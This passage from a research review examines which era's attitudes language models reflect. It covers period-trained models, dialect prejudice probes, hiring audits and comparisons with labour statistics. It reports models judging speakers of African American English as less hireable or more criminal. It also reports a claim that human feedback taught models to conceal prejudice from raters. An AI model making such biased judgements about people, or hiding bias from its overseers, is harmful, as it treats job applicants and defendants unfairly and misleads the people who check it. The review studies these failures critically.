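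But the measure mostly detects unfamiliar words. The Polish for "Second World War" scores only 0.73 bits per byte, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900, while "NKWD", the Soviet secret police, scores 8.17. Attitudes are usually expressed in ordinary words. A leaked essay from 1970 arguing that women make good judges might contain no words unfamiliar to a reader in 1910, so a test like this could miss it.

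Even when a cutoff is clean, it only gives the latest year a training text could come from, and the real coverage may stop earlier. Liu scored the model on histories that later scholars had compiled year by year. Starting in the 1820s, well before the cutoff, the histories became harder for the model to predict than for a modern model, because the court chronicles that dominate the later part of the training collection end in 1820. When Liu added later court records to the training data for a smaller version of the model, about half of the extra difficulty disappeared.

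### A modern judge of old answers

A period model also needs post-training before it can hold a conversation, and there are no chat records from 1930. Levine and colleagues began with old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate talkie's answers, and trained talkie toward the answers it rated higher. Talkie's average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. They finished with conversations between talkie and another Claude model.

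Levine and colleagues say that this kind of feedback inevitably makes the model's behaviour anachronistic. After it, the 7-billion version wrote in the numbered lists of modern web articles. Whether the feedback also softened what talkie says about race or women is unknown. The judge rated how well answers followed instructions, but it might still have given higher marks to answers that suited present-day taste. One way to check would be to compare the moral judgements produced by the base and conversational versions.

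Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern influence out of TypewriterLM's post-training by restricting the vocabulary. Every answer comes from a passage written before 1914 and may use only the words of that passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". Some modern influence remains, because a current model wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples and current models helped select which examples to keep.

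### Teaching a modern model old novels

Training a model from scratch is expensive. A cheaper method, called fine-tuning, is to train a finished modern model a little further on old text. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, did this with 593 novels, nearly all from American bestseller lists, published or popular between 1950 and 2019. They made seven versions of each of three models, one per decade. They had each version complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times each, and used GPT-4 to sort the answers.

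The table gives some of the results for Llama 3 70B, one of the three models, as percentages of the 50 answers. The last column comes from a sentence about someone defacing a monument.

| Novels from | Chief executive is a woman | Mathematician is Black | Person defacing a monument is Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 28% | 22% |
| 1960s | 4% | 26% | 34% |
| 1980s | 4% | 22% | 36% |
| 1990s | 12% | 28% | 26% |
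| 2000s | 12% | 14% | 38% |
| 2010s | 22% | 6% | 48% |

Madhusudan and colleagues connect the rise in female chief executives in the 1990s with the feminism of that decade, and the rise in the figure for Muslims (last column) in the 2000s with the attacks of September 11. They found similar trends in the other two models, and they present such links as hypotheses. These are based on few answers, and the increase from 4% to 12% is only from two answers to six. The figure for Muslims was already 34% in the 1960s and 36% in the 1980s, so the jump after 2001 looks large mainly because the 1990s were low.

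The researchers concluded that these answers came mainly from the novels rather than from the modern model underneath. Each model's answers changed after fine-tuning, and the three models then gave similar answers, making the nurse a woman in 73%, 69% and 72% of cases. To check whether it mattered if a model had already seen the books, the researchers fine-tuned one model separately on novels inside and outside a well-known training collection. It learned the names in both sets about equally well.

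The argument from similarity is weak, because nearly any modern model links nurses with women before it is fine-tuned on these novels. The three models differed on other prompts. The top physics student was a woman in 47% of one model's answers and 15% of another's. The researchers also report that "CEO" did not appear in their 1950s novels when they tried to build word embeddings from them. They count the fine-tuned model's ability to answer anyway as an advantage. But the model must then have learned what a CEO is from its earlier training, so the 8% reflects both that training and the novels.

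Comparing decades is more convincing because every version of Llama started from the same model. If enough answers change from one decade's version to the next, the novels are probably the reason. The level in any one decade is much harder to interpret. For example, I doubt that 28% of the mathematicians in 1950s bestsellers were Black.

### Asking a modern model to play the part

The simplest method is to tell a current chatbot to answer like someone from 1910. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. They had it continue passages from books published from 1905 to 1914, and used a separate program to estimate when each continuation was written. They measured how far the estimated dates differed from those for real passages, on a scale where 0 means no difference. GPT-4o scored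 0.310 with one example of period prose and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples did not help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006.

Fine-tuning a smaller version of GPT-4o on about two thousand passages lowered the score to 0.002, so by this measure its writing was almost the same as real period writing. In a separate test, human experts saw four answers to a question and had to pick the one from a period book. This test used versions of the smaller model fine-tuned on only about 200 passages each. The experts chose the real passage 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. They would have chosen a perfect imitation about as often as the real passage.

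The experts found it hard to judge a passage by itself, especially one about other peoples. Underwood and colleagues ask, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Readers today have no reliable sense of this and may accept a caricature because they expect it.

Newer models have narrowed the gap. In *Chronologic*, commercial models beat the period models at writing free-form answers, although the period models did best when the test measured only the probabilities of given answers. No model was fully convincing. A current commercial model is probably the better choice for producing a readable imitation.

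Even a well-written imitation is flawed as evidence of past attitudes, though, because a modern model has also learned from what people have since written about the Victorians, including novels, films and jokes. If it is told to be Victorian, it may reproduce what we now believe about Victorians. Underwood and colleagues expect "stilted references to propriety" from such a request. Present beliefs about the past are therefore a fifth possible target, in addition to the four in the engineer example.

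### Whose views the old text holds

Even a period model with no leakage and no modern judge would learn from people whose work was printed and kept by libraries. Yakura and colleagues point out that this over-represents educated people with ties to institutions and leaves little trace of everyday speech or marginalized groups. Scanning then selects among the surviving works. Four fifths of Kocur's Polish text comes from one digitizing institution, and Liu's Chinese books lean toward official histories, commentaries on the classics, and religious canons. Farm workers in 1840 wrote almost nothing that appears in any of these collections, so a model trained on them may describe farm workers at length based only on what other people wrote.

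What people printed can also differ from what they thought. A newspaper editor might run a hostile column because it sold papers, and a reader might buy the paper for the grain prices. *Chronologic* gives this as a reason to doubt that historical models will recover how people in the past thought, and adds that combining many documents in one model may obscure the differences between their writers.

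Those differences could be large. One of its questions asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A British colonial commission of 1882 credited Macaulay's advocacy. An Indian nationalist historian, writing in 1922, answered that Indians themselves had introduced it and had founded a college long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. Both views come from the period, so if a user asks a period model the question without saying whose view is wanted, the answer will depend on the wording of the prompt and on which side wrote more of the surviving text.

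## Which period's attitudes do current chatbots show?

Unlike a period model, which has one known cutoff, a current chatbot learns from text of many periods, and post-training then changes how it answers, so nobody has chosen a year for its attitudes. Researchers have compared chatbots' outputs with surveys from different years to find the closest match, and the result depends on what they ask. Chatbots' answers to opinion questions fit recent surveys best. But when researchers showed language models a sentence in a stigmatized dialect and asked what its writer was like, the traits the models gave were most similar to those in a survey from 1933.

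### Answers to an opinion survey

The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about politics, religion and ethics since 1981, in rounds called waves. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) put the survey's questions to several language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. To compare periods, they used the 75 opinion questions common to the fifth, sixth and seventh waves.

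For each question, the model gave a percentage for every possible answer, and the researchers compared these with the percentages of people in a country who chose each one. Their alignment score is

A = average over all questions of [1 − WD / (N − 1)],

where N is the number of possible answers. WD, the Wasserstein distance, is the least movement that turns one set of percentages into the other, counting each share by the number of steps it moves. Suppose that 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of people chose the four answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the model gave 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%. Moving 10% across three steps makes the two match, so the distance is 0.3 and the score is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9.

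High scores are easy to get on this scale. In the same example, a model that assigned 25% to every answer would score 0.83. GPT-5 had the highest average of the models tested, 0.86 across the 66 countries and regions in the latest wave.

Answers from both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest wave of the survey better than the two before it. The survey runs about every five years, and the earliest of these three waves dates from the mid-2000s. The result shows that the answers fit recent opinion better than opinion ten or fifteen years earlier, but not how well they fit opinion in 1950.

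The choice of countries also favoured the latest wave. Liu and colleagues kept a country only if the model matched its latest wave about as well as the average answers of all countries did, within 0.02. This left Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay for GPT-5, and seven places, including the United States and Germany, for DeepSeek-R1. Since the models matched most countries less well than the average did, this rule tends to pick places where the fit to the latest wave happened to be good. Choosing the countries by an earlier wave, or using all of them, would show how much this matters.

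The wording of the prompt is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know a chatbot's own attitudes. The model had to answer "based on your understanding of how humans may respond", so each answer is a forecast of what people think. A chatbot could correctly forecast that most people now accept women as political leaders and still write worse references for women than for men.

The forecasts also match contemporary opinion more closely in some countries than in others. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons for the fit with recent waves: present-day people supply the feedback used in post-training, and recent years have left more text online. They also assume that matching current opinion is desirable.

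### Judging a speaker by dialect

Researchers can also give a model a hint about who someone is and see what it infers. They distinguish overt stereotypes, which appear when a prompt names a group, from covert ones, which appear when the prompt only hints at the group.

The best-known study of the difference is by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. Their hint was African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. They adapted a technique that linguists have used since the 1960s, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The version for language models, matched guise probing, works like this:

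1. The researchers take pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner has "I am" in place of "I be". They had 2,019 such pairs, made from tweets and their translations.
2. They put each text into an unfinished sentence, such as one that begins "A person who says", quotes the text and ends with "tends to be". The sentence never mentions race.
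3. They record the probability that the model gives to each adjective on a list as the next word.
4. For each adjective x, they calculate

q(x) = average over all pairs of log [P(x after the African American English text) / P(x after the standard text)].

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after the African American English text and 0.2% after its partner, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average across pairs means that the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English.

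5. They rank the adjectives by this score.

Because the two texts in a pair mean the same thing, any difference in their scores must come from the dialect. The researchers repeated the procedure with nine wordings of the sentence. They also repeated it with unpaired tweets, since people who write in different dialects tend to write about different things. They tested GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are all old models now.

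### The match with 1933

Hofmann and colleagues took adjectives from the Princeton surveys of ethnic stereotypes, using the answers about Black Americans from 1933, 1951 and 1969, and from a repeat of the survey published in 2012. They then measured how high a model ranked each year's top five adjectives.

The measure builds on average precision. Suppose that a survey's top two adjectives stand second and fifth in the model's ranking. At second place, one of the two adjectives so far is from the survey (1/2), and at fifth place, two of the five are (2/5). The average precision is the mean of these, 0.45. The agreement score is the mean of five such values:

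MAP = (1/5) × [AP(top 1) + AP(top 2) + ... + AP(top 5)].

This gives extra weight to the survey's most popular adjectives, since the first one counts in all five terms. A perfect match scores 1, and random rankings average 0.16.

To measure overt stereotypes, the researchers replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "White". The table shows simple averages of the scores they report for four models. GPT-4 is missing because OpenAI did not give access to the probabilities of all the adjectives.

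| Survey | Covert | Overt | Overt, without RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1951 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 1969 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 2012 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The covert result is consistent across all four models, which agreed most with attitudes from 1933 and least with those from 2012, where none did detectably better than chance. The overt result is much weaker. Its peak in 2012 comes mainly from RoBERTa, which scored 0.41, and without RoBERTa the highest average is for 1969. Most overt scores are also too close to chance to show much about any year.

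When asked explicitly about Black people, GPT-4 favoured the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". But its top adjectives for writers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

Dialect affected the models' decisions as well as their choice of adjectives. In a test unlike any real trial, the researchers told each model that a person was accused of an unspecified crime, gave one of the tweets as the person's statement, and asked for a verdict. GPT-4 convicted 49.8% of the writers of African American English and 35.3% of the others, although the tweets had nothing to do with any crime.

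### Where the stereotype came from

The likeness to 1933 is meaningful only if the models were reacting to this dialect in particular. Hofmann and colleagues tested two other explanations on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. They measured "stereotype strength", the average q of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype minus the average q of the other adjectives.

The researchers tested whether the models react badly to any dialect, or to any departure from standard English. On translations of the same stories, African American English had a strength of 0.029, Appalachian English 0.015 and Indian English 0.006, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers then gave each word of the standard tweets a one-in-four chance of a random change, such as a missing letter. The altered tweets had a strength of 0.048, compared with 0.097 for the real dialect, even though they were harder for the models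 to predict. An invented error, "he am going", had no effect.

These tests are good evidence that something specific to African American English matters. They also show that it does not explain the whole effect, since random damage produced an effect half as large.

The stereotype's origin is harder to determine. The models only partly reproduced the 1933 list. Students that year chose "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid", while GPT-2's top five were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". The two lists share "lazy", "ignorant" and "stupid", which were the only insults among the students' choices. Across the whole list of adjectives, the less favourable an adjective was, the more strongly the models linked it with the dialect (a correlation of −0.64). Answers in the 2012 survey showed no such pattern.

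The survey lists became kinder over time. The 1933 list starts with two insults, while those of 1951 and 1969 start with "musical". A model that simply ranked insults first would therefore match the 1933 list best and each later list less well, even if all its training text dated from 2000 or later. Researchers could check for this by comparing the models' rankings with the 1933 lists for other groups that the students disliked. If those lists fit equally well, the models tend to choose insults in general and have no particular link with the 1933 stereotype.

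The surveys also measured attitudes toward a named group, while the probe measures associations with people who write in a certain way. Hofmann and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people judged a speaker with an alibi as more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English. So the models' inferences may match what many people today think when they hear the dialect, even though few would now say the same about Black Americans in a survey. The researchers think the prejudice entered the models through web text, and they mention parodies of the dialect as a drastic example. If they are right, an attitude recorded in 1933 reached the models through what people wrote online decades later.

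An overlap of adjectives can show that a model's inferences are hostile and closer to an old stereotype than to the answers people now give in surveys, but not that the model learned them from old books. To test that, researchers would have to change the training text, for example by running the same probe on period models with different cutoff dates.

### The same test on newer models

Researchers have since found dialect prejudice in newer systems. The largest of these studies, Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), tested 19 models from nine organizations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether the writer was hireable.

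With 15 pairs of self-introductions that differed only in dialect, all 19 models rated writers as hireable less often when they used African American English, by 30.5 percentage points on average. Sixteen models also rated these writers as less intelligent, with an average gap of 17.9 points. The largest gap, 77.4 points, was for professional tone, but it is the least informative of the three because it could reflect the convention that offices expect standard English rather than a judgment about the writer. No such convention explains the gap in intelligence ratings.

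Törnberg also tested names by replacing a name typical of White Americans with one typical of another group in 211 short biographies, leaving everything else unchanged. A Black name raised the "hireable" rating in all 19 models, by 3.1 points on average. So the same models slightly favoured Black people when names indicated race but strongly disfavoured them when dialect did. However, eighteen models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6.0 points on average. Eighteen also rated them as more aggressive, but that gap was 1.2 points and statistically significant in only one model.

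Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, repeated part of the original study on three models, using 15 pairs of sentences. The models had to choose three adjectives from a short list. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "lazy" for three of the 15 standard sentences and ten of the 15 in African American English. Phi-4 Mini chose it for three and eight, and Llama 3.2 for ten and fourteen. The sample is tiny, and the models had few neutral options, since at least half of the six adjectives named in the task were insults or compliments about intelligence. The direction of the difference still agrees with the larger studies.

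The gap can widen when a model compares people directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini to rate each tweet in the original study's 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. Sometimes the models saw one tweet at a time, and sometimes both versions together. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

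When the models rated one tweet at a time, they rated the standard version better on nearly every trait. The gaps were largest for traits closely tied to language, such as "articulation", where d was between 0.59 and 0.69. When the models rated the two versions side by side, most of the gaps grew, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase. An employer who asks a chatbot to rank applicants is closer to the side-by-side setting.

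Kondapally and colleagues also report a result that contradicts the earlier study, in which Hofmann and colleagues found that overt stereotypes were much more favourable than covert ones. When models saw the tweets side by side, telling them which dialect each tweet was in widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. When the models saw one tweet at a time, the label did not generally widen the gaps, and it narrowed them for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama.

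Part of the disagreement comes from the word "overt". The earlier study used it for prompts that named a race and contained no dialect, while the later study used it for prompts that named a dialect, never a race, and still contained the tweet. GPT-4 could therefore call Black people "brilliant" in response to the first kind of prompt while GPT-4o mini rated a labelled tweet lower in response to the second. The later result does rule out a more hopeful reading of the earlier one, that a model will judge fairly once the prompt makes the group explicit.

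### Sorting words and inventing characters

Dialect is one kind of hint. Another method borrows from the Implicit Association Test. Timing a chatbot's responses, as that test does with people, would be pointless, so a version by Bai and colleagues, which *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes and uses, has the chatbot sort words between two groups. The score is

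(share of one set of words given to the group the stereotype predicts) + (the same share for the opposite set) − 1.

Suppose a chatbot has to label career words and family words with "Ben" or "Julia". If it labels 7 of 8 career words "Ben" and 6 of 8 family words "Julia", its bias score is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. A chatbot that labels everything "Ben" scores zero. Bai and colleagues used this test and found consistent stereotypes in models that showed little bias when asked about groups directly. The later study compared ordinary answers with answers given after written reasoning, and found that reasoning reduced the bias only in some cases.

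An obvious weakness of the test is that the chatbot must assign every word to someone, so it may treat the task as a puzzle and give the expected pairing. The score also doesn't show which period's attitudes the pairings reflect. Linking men with careers would fit the beliefs of 1950, many people's beliefs now, and to some extent the employment figures from both periods.

In *From Myth to Model*, Gutman and Gilead (2026) studied stereotypes of Jews less directly. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes*, GPT-4 Turbo produced 252 names, half of them Jewish, for American men and women aged 18 to 80. It then wrote a 100-word biography for each name, in the role of a novelist skilled at matching names to characters. The researchers removed any mention of religion and had AI systems rate the characters. The systems rated characters created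 from Jewish names as more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive, and as less warm and likeable. DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

Gutman and Gilead connect this with a long history of writing that portrays Jews as clever people who disrupt society. The results do resemble that writing, but they probably overstate what would appear in an ordinary biography, because an instruction to match names to characters encourages the use of whatever associations a model has. The evidence about which period the association reflects is also mixed. The Jewish Chronicle reports that people in the United States gave similar results for the same characters. If they were rating the finished biographies, this confirms that the texts convey those traits but doesn't show whether the association is a relic or a current belief. It could be both, since people can still hold an old prejudice.

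### Hiring audits point in different directions

If chatbots simply repeated the attitudes in their training text, they should favour the people that employers have traditionally favoured. Hiring audits test this by sending a model pairs of job applications that are identical except for the name.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran 24,024 such pairs through each of 14 models, using real American job advertisements. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a first interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered "yes" for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. In a field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies, the gap was about 1.6 points. This model's bias therefore resembled that of present-day employers, and attitudes from 1933 are not needed to explain it.

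None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear preference by race or sex.

Other audits also found that models favor women, but they differ on how strongly and how consistently. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews one study of ten models, in which seven were biased against men in at least one industry, and another covering 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred women. It also reports a contrasting result, and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how researchers framed the task and on gendered language in the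 job descriptions.

An audit's findings also depend on what it compares. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared applications with names to the same applications without any. A Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score whenever the name suggested a race, whether Black, Hispanic or White. An audit that compared only Black and White names would have missed this, because both lowered the score.

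These differences are all much smaller than Törnberg's 30-point gap for dialect. An employer who tests a screening program only by swapping names could find a slight preference for Black applicants and conclude that the program does them no harm. That conclusion could be badly wrong if the applications include a cover letter in the applicant's own words.

### What post-training changes

The usual explanation for the split is that post-training corrected the prejudice people could see. In one common form of post-training, human raters compare a chatbot's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Any rater will notice an answer that insults Black people by name and mark it down. But if the chatbot reads a message in African American English and suggests that the writer apply for work as a cook, the suggestion looks reasonable. The prejudice shows only if someone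 sends the same message in standard English and the chatbot suggests work as an economist, and a rater who sees one conversation at a time never makes that comparison.

Hofmann and colleagues have the most direct evidence for this account. They compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the top overt adjectives, those given for named groups, rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The average for the top covert adjectives, those inferred from dialect, went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that feedback teaches models to conceal their racism. The results also fit a plainer description, that feedback changed the answers about named groups but had no detectable effect on the inferences from dialect.

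The comparison covers only one pair of models and nine prompt wordings, so it could have missed a moderate improvement in the covert adjectives. OpenAI has also never published full details of GPT-3.5's training, and other changes may have contributed.

The hiring audits fit the explanation less well than they first appear to. GPT-3.5-turbo was also trained on human feedback but still favoured White names, so feedback alone was evidently not enough to remove this bias. Törnberg suggests that companies later targeted it because swapping names is a well-known test, and that they overcorrected. Gao and colleagues propose a similar explanation. Neither study tested the idea, since both compared finished models, which differ in their training text and size as well as in their post-training. Meta's two models in the audit show that other factors can matter a great deal. The smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B,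 favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger one, released four months later, showed no clear preference.

Covert bias has proved difficult to remove. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gaps between the two versions' scores shrank for some traits, such as laziness and incoherence, but grew for others, including intelligence. The results were just as uneven when it rated the two versions side by side.

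OLMo 3 and its published intermediate versions already allow a better test of the whole explanation. Researchers could run matched guise probing on each version, along with prompts that name Black people directly. This would show whether the overt and covert results start out similar and at which stage they diverge.

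## How can a model's picture of a group be checked against statistics?

Running bias tests on each version of OLMo 3 could show when a model's answers about a group change, but not whether they become more accurate. Researchers can check accuracy for occupations because governments estimate how many men and women do each job. As in the OLMo 3 study, researchers can compare the official share of women in a job with the share among fictional workers a model generates. The same method works for anything someone has counted, such as how often a disease occurs in each group. Unlike the correlations between word embeddings and the census, this comparison shows whether the model's differences between groups are the right size.

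### Counting the outputs

Most of these studies take their official figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They also need enough model outputs to rule out chance. If half the engineers a model generates are women, a sample of 100 can easily be off by ten percentage points, while a sample of 10,000 will rarely be off by more than one.

A person or program also has to label each character as a man or a woman. To test the model that labeled OLMo 3's characters, Gadhia and colleagues ran it on 9,600 other stories whose prompts had stated the character's gender. Its label matched the prompt in 90.5% of cases, was the other gender in 5.5% and was neither in 4.0%.

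Errors of this size matter most for jobs held mostly by one sex. Women are about 4% of American car mechanics. If a chatbot made every mechanic a man and the classifier mistook 5.5% of them for women, the measured share of women would be close to the real one.

### Which workers, where and when

The official figure for a job depends on which workers it counts. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) tested the image generator Stable Diffusion on 20 jobs, including "cleaner". American statistics have no single category for cleaners. Women are about 29% of janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners, so the researchers used a weighted average of 46%. If a generator drew 60% of its cleaners as women, that would be too many compared with the average but far too few compared with the figure for housekeepers. The figure for "scientist" also depends on who is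 counted, since women are 48% of the whole category but about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists.

Whether a model overstates or understates a pattern can also depend on the age group used for comparison. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percentage of women in service occupations highest among 16- to 19-year-olds* (2026) reports that 46.8% of employed women in that age group had service jobs in 2025. Among employed women of all ages, the share was 20.0% in 2024. If a chatbot gave service jobs to 35% of the working women it described, that share would be too high for women in general but too low for teenagers. Likewise, a story about a newly qualified vet should be compared with figures for recent graduates, because women make up a larger share of them than of the profession as a whole.

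Many prompts don't mention a country. "A photo of a teacher" could show a teacher anywhere, so a mismatch with American figures is an error only if the user wanted an American teacher. The figures also go out of date. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used WinoBias, a popular set of test sentences that classes jobs as male or female according to which sex held most of them in 2017. Using old figures does little harm for nurses, but it can mislabel a job whose majority has since changed.

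### Too large a gap, or an old one

Suppose women hold 30% of the posts in some job, but make up only 10% of the people a model shows in it. The model could be exaggerating the current imbalance or, if women's share used to be 10%, reproducing an outdated one.

Converting shares into log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], helps measure exaggeration because log-odds are zero at 50% and equally far from zero for 30% and 70%. If the real share is 30% and the model's is 10%, the log-odds are about −0.85 and −2.20, so the model's distance from an even split is about 2.6 times too large. This ratio doesn't show whether the model is exaggerating or lagging, because a model that reflected an older share of 10% would give the same result.

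Jobs that have changed from mostly male to mostly female can be used to tell the two explanations apart, because a model that exaggerates the present majority will show too many women, and one that lags behind the change will show too few. Most American veterinarians were men a few decades ago, but 67.2% were women in 2024, according to Data USA, a website that presents government statistics.

A model could also tilt toward men in every job. The table shows how each fault would change the model's figures for three jobs. The sizes of the faults are chosen so that exaggeration and tilt both turn 30% into 10%. The 30% job and the earlier figure for vets are invented, and the other two jobs are assumed not to have changed.

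| Job | Women now | Women in the earlier year | Exaggeration shows | Lag shows | Tilt toward men shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged job | 30% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Veterinarian | 67% | 30% | 87% | 30% | 35% |
| Nurse | 87% | 87% | 99% | 87% | 63% |

A researcher can use veterinarians to tell exaggeration from lag, but lag and a tilt toward men give nearly the same result for that job. Jobs where the share of men has not changed can separate those two, because lag has no effect there. A good test therefore needs many jobs with different histories. The American Institute for Boys and Men has compiled fifty years of American data in which some occupations changed greatly and others hardly at all. Its series covers only workers aged 25 to 54, so a researcher should take both the old and the new figures from it rather than mix it with figures for all ages.

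### Why people exaggerate

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, offer a mathematical account of exaggeration in people. They start from the belief that people in Florida are old. Only about 17% of Floridians are 65 or over, so most are not. But the share is higher than in the rest of the country, where it is about 13%, and this makes old people "representative" of Florida. The measure of representativeness for a trait t in a group G is the ratio

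R = P(t | G) / P(t | comparison group).

When people think about a group, the traits with the highest ratios come to mind first and get too much weight. In one version of the model, the share that people believe is proportional to

P(t | G) × R^ρ,

where ρ measures how strongly representativeness distorts belief. At ρ = 0 beliefs are accurate. At ρ = 1, the 17% of Floridians who are old become about 22%.

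With only two traits, such as man and woman, the formula reduces to

believed log-odds = (1 + ρ) × (true log-odds in G) − ρ × (log-odds in the comparison group).

Women were 47% of all employed Americans in 2024, so if the comparison group is the whole workforce, the last term is close to zero and the formula essentially just multiplies the log-odds. The exaggeration in the table corresponds to a ρ of about 1.6.

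The result depends heavily on the comparison group, however. If someone with the same ρ contrasts vets with nurses, the formula gives a belief that only 24% of vets are women, so exaggeration can look like lag. Anyone who tests a model on vets should avoid mentioning nurses in the same prompt, or should vary the comparison group and see whether the answer changes.

Bordalo and colleagues tested this dependence on context with cartoon children. Participants saw 25 girls, 13 in purple shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 boys. Some saw boys in the same mix of colours, while others saw 13 boys in purple and 12 in blue, so that only girls wore green. The girls were identical in both cases, and the researchers made the same comparison for the boys' blue shirts. The share of participants who remembered the rarer colour as a group's most common colour rose from 35% to 46% when only that group wore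 it.

According to the theory, stereotypes usually contain a "kernel of truth" because they exaggerate real differences, though a particular stereotype may not. In the research that Bordalo and colleagues review, beliefs about age groups and political parties tend to be exaggerated, but the findings on race and gender are mixed, with many studies reporting roughly accurate beliefs.

### Do language models do the same?

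Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, applied the theory to six models, using American political parties. In a national survey, Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on scales, mostly from 1 to 7, for issues such as health insurance. The models had to place each party on the same scales. The researchers then calculated the exaggeration γ from

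predicted average for one party = (1 + γ) × (its true average) − γ × (the other party's true average).

If Republicans average 5 and Democrats 3, a γ of 0.5 means that the Republican average is estimated at 6. The average γ was 0.89 for GPT-4, 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the other four models. People who answered the same question had a γ of 0.44. On average, all six models exaggerated more than people did, although the values varied widely between issues.

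Part of this exaggeration may come from a difference in the questions rather than from error. Survey respondents gave their own positions, while the models estimated the party's, and a party's official position can be more extreme than its average voter's. This doesn't affect the comparison with people's guesses, because the people guessing answered the same question about the party as the models.

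The evidence that representativeness causes the exaggeration is weaker. In a separate calculation, all six models' predictions for Democrats shifted as the theory implies, but GPT-4's and Llama 2's predictions for Republicans did not. A language model could also exaggerate for reasons unrelated to human memory. Reporting bias may have exaggerated the difference between the groups in the training text, and the way a model selects words can enlarge it.

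### Chatbots that invent workers

*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023), an early study of chatbots, used sentences that did not make clear which worker a pronoun referred to. According to Gadhia and colleagues' summary, the models linked jobs with the stereotypical sex more strongly than American labour figures justify.

In newer studies, models write whole characters. For *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), four models wrote more than 1.5 million short profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, which the researchers compared with official figures for 2023. Each request went into a new conversation, so the models could not adjust a profile to balance earlier ones.

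The models showed far less variety than the real workforce. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker the same sex, while GPT-4 did so for 99% of workers and Gemini 2.5 for 89%. The models may have learned extremely exaggerated proportions, or they may have learned quite accurate ones and left out the minority by choosing the most likely word, as in the example of the invented engineers. The probabilities that a model assigns to "male" and "female" would show which explanation is right.

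In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model (16%), the model portrayed most workers as women in a mostly male job, or as men in a mostly female job. In 20 of those 27, it wrongly portrayed most workers as women. In the United States, 23% of chefs are women, but all four models portrayed most chefs as women, with shares from 59% to 100%. Gemini portrayed 78% of its engineers as women, while the true share is 15%.

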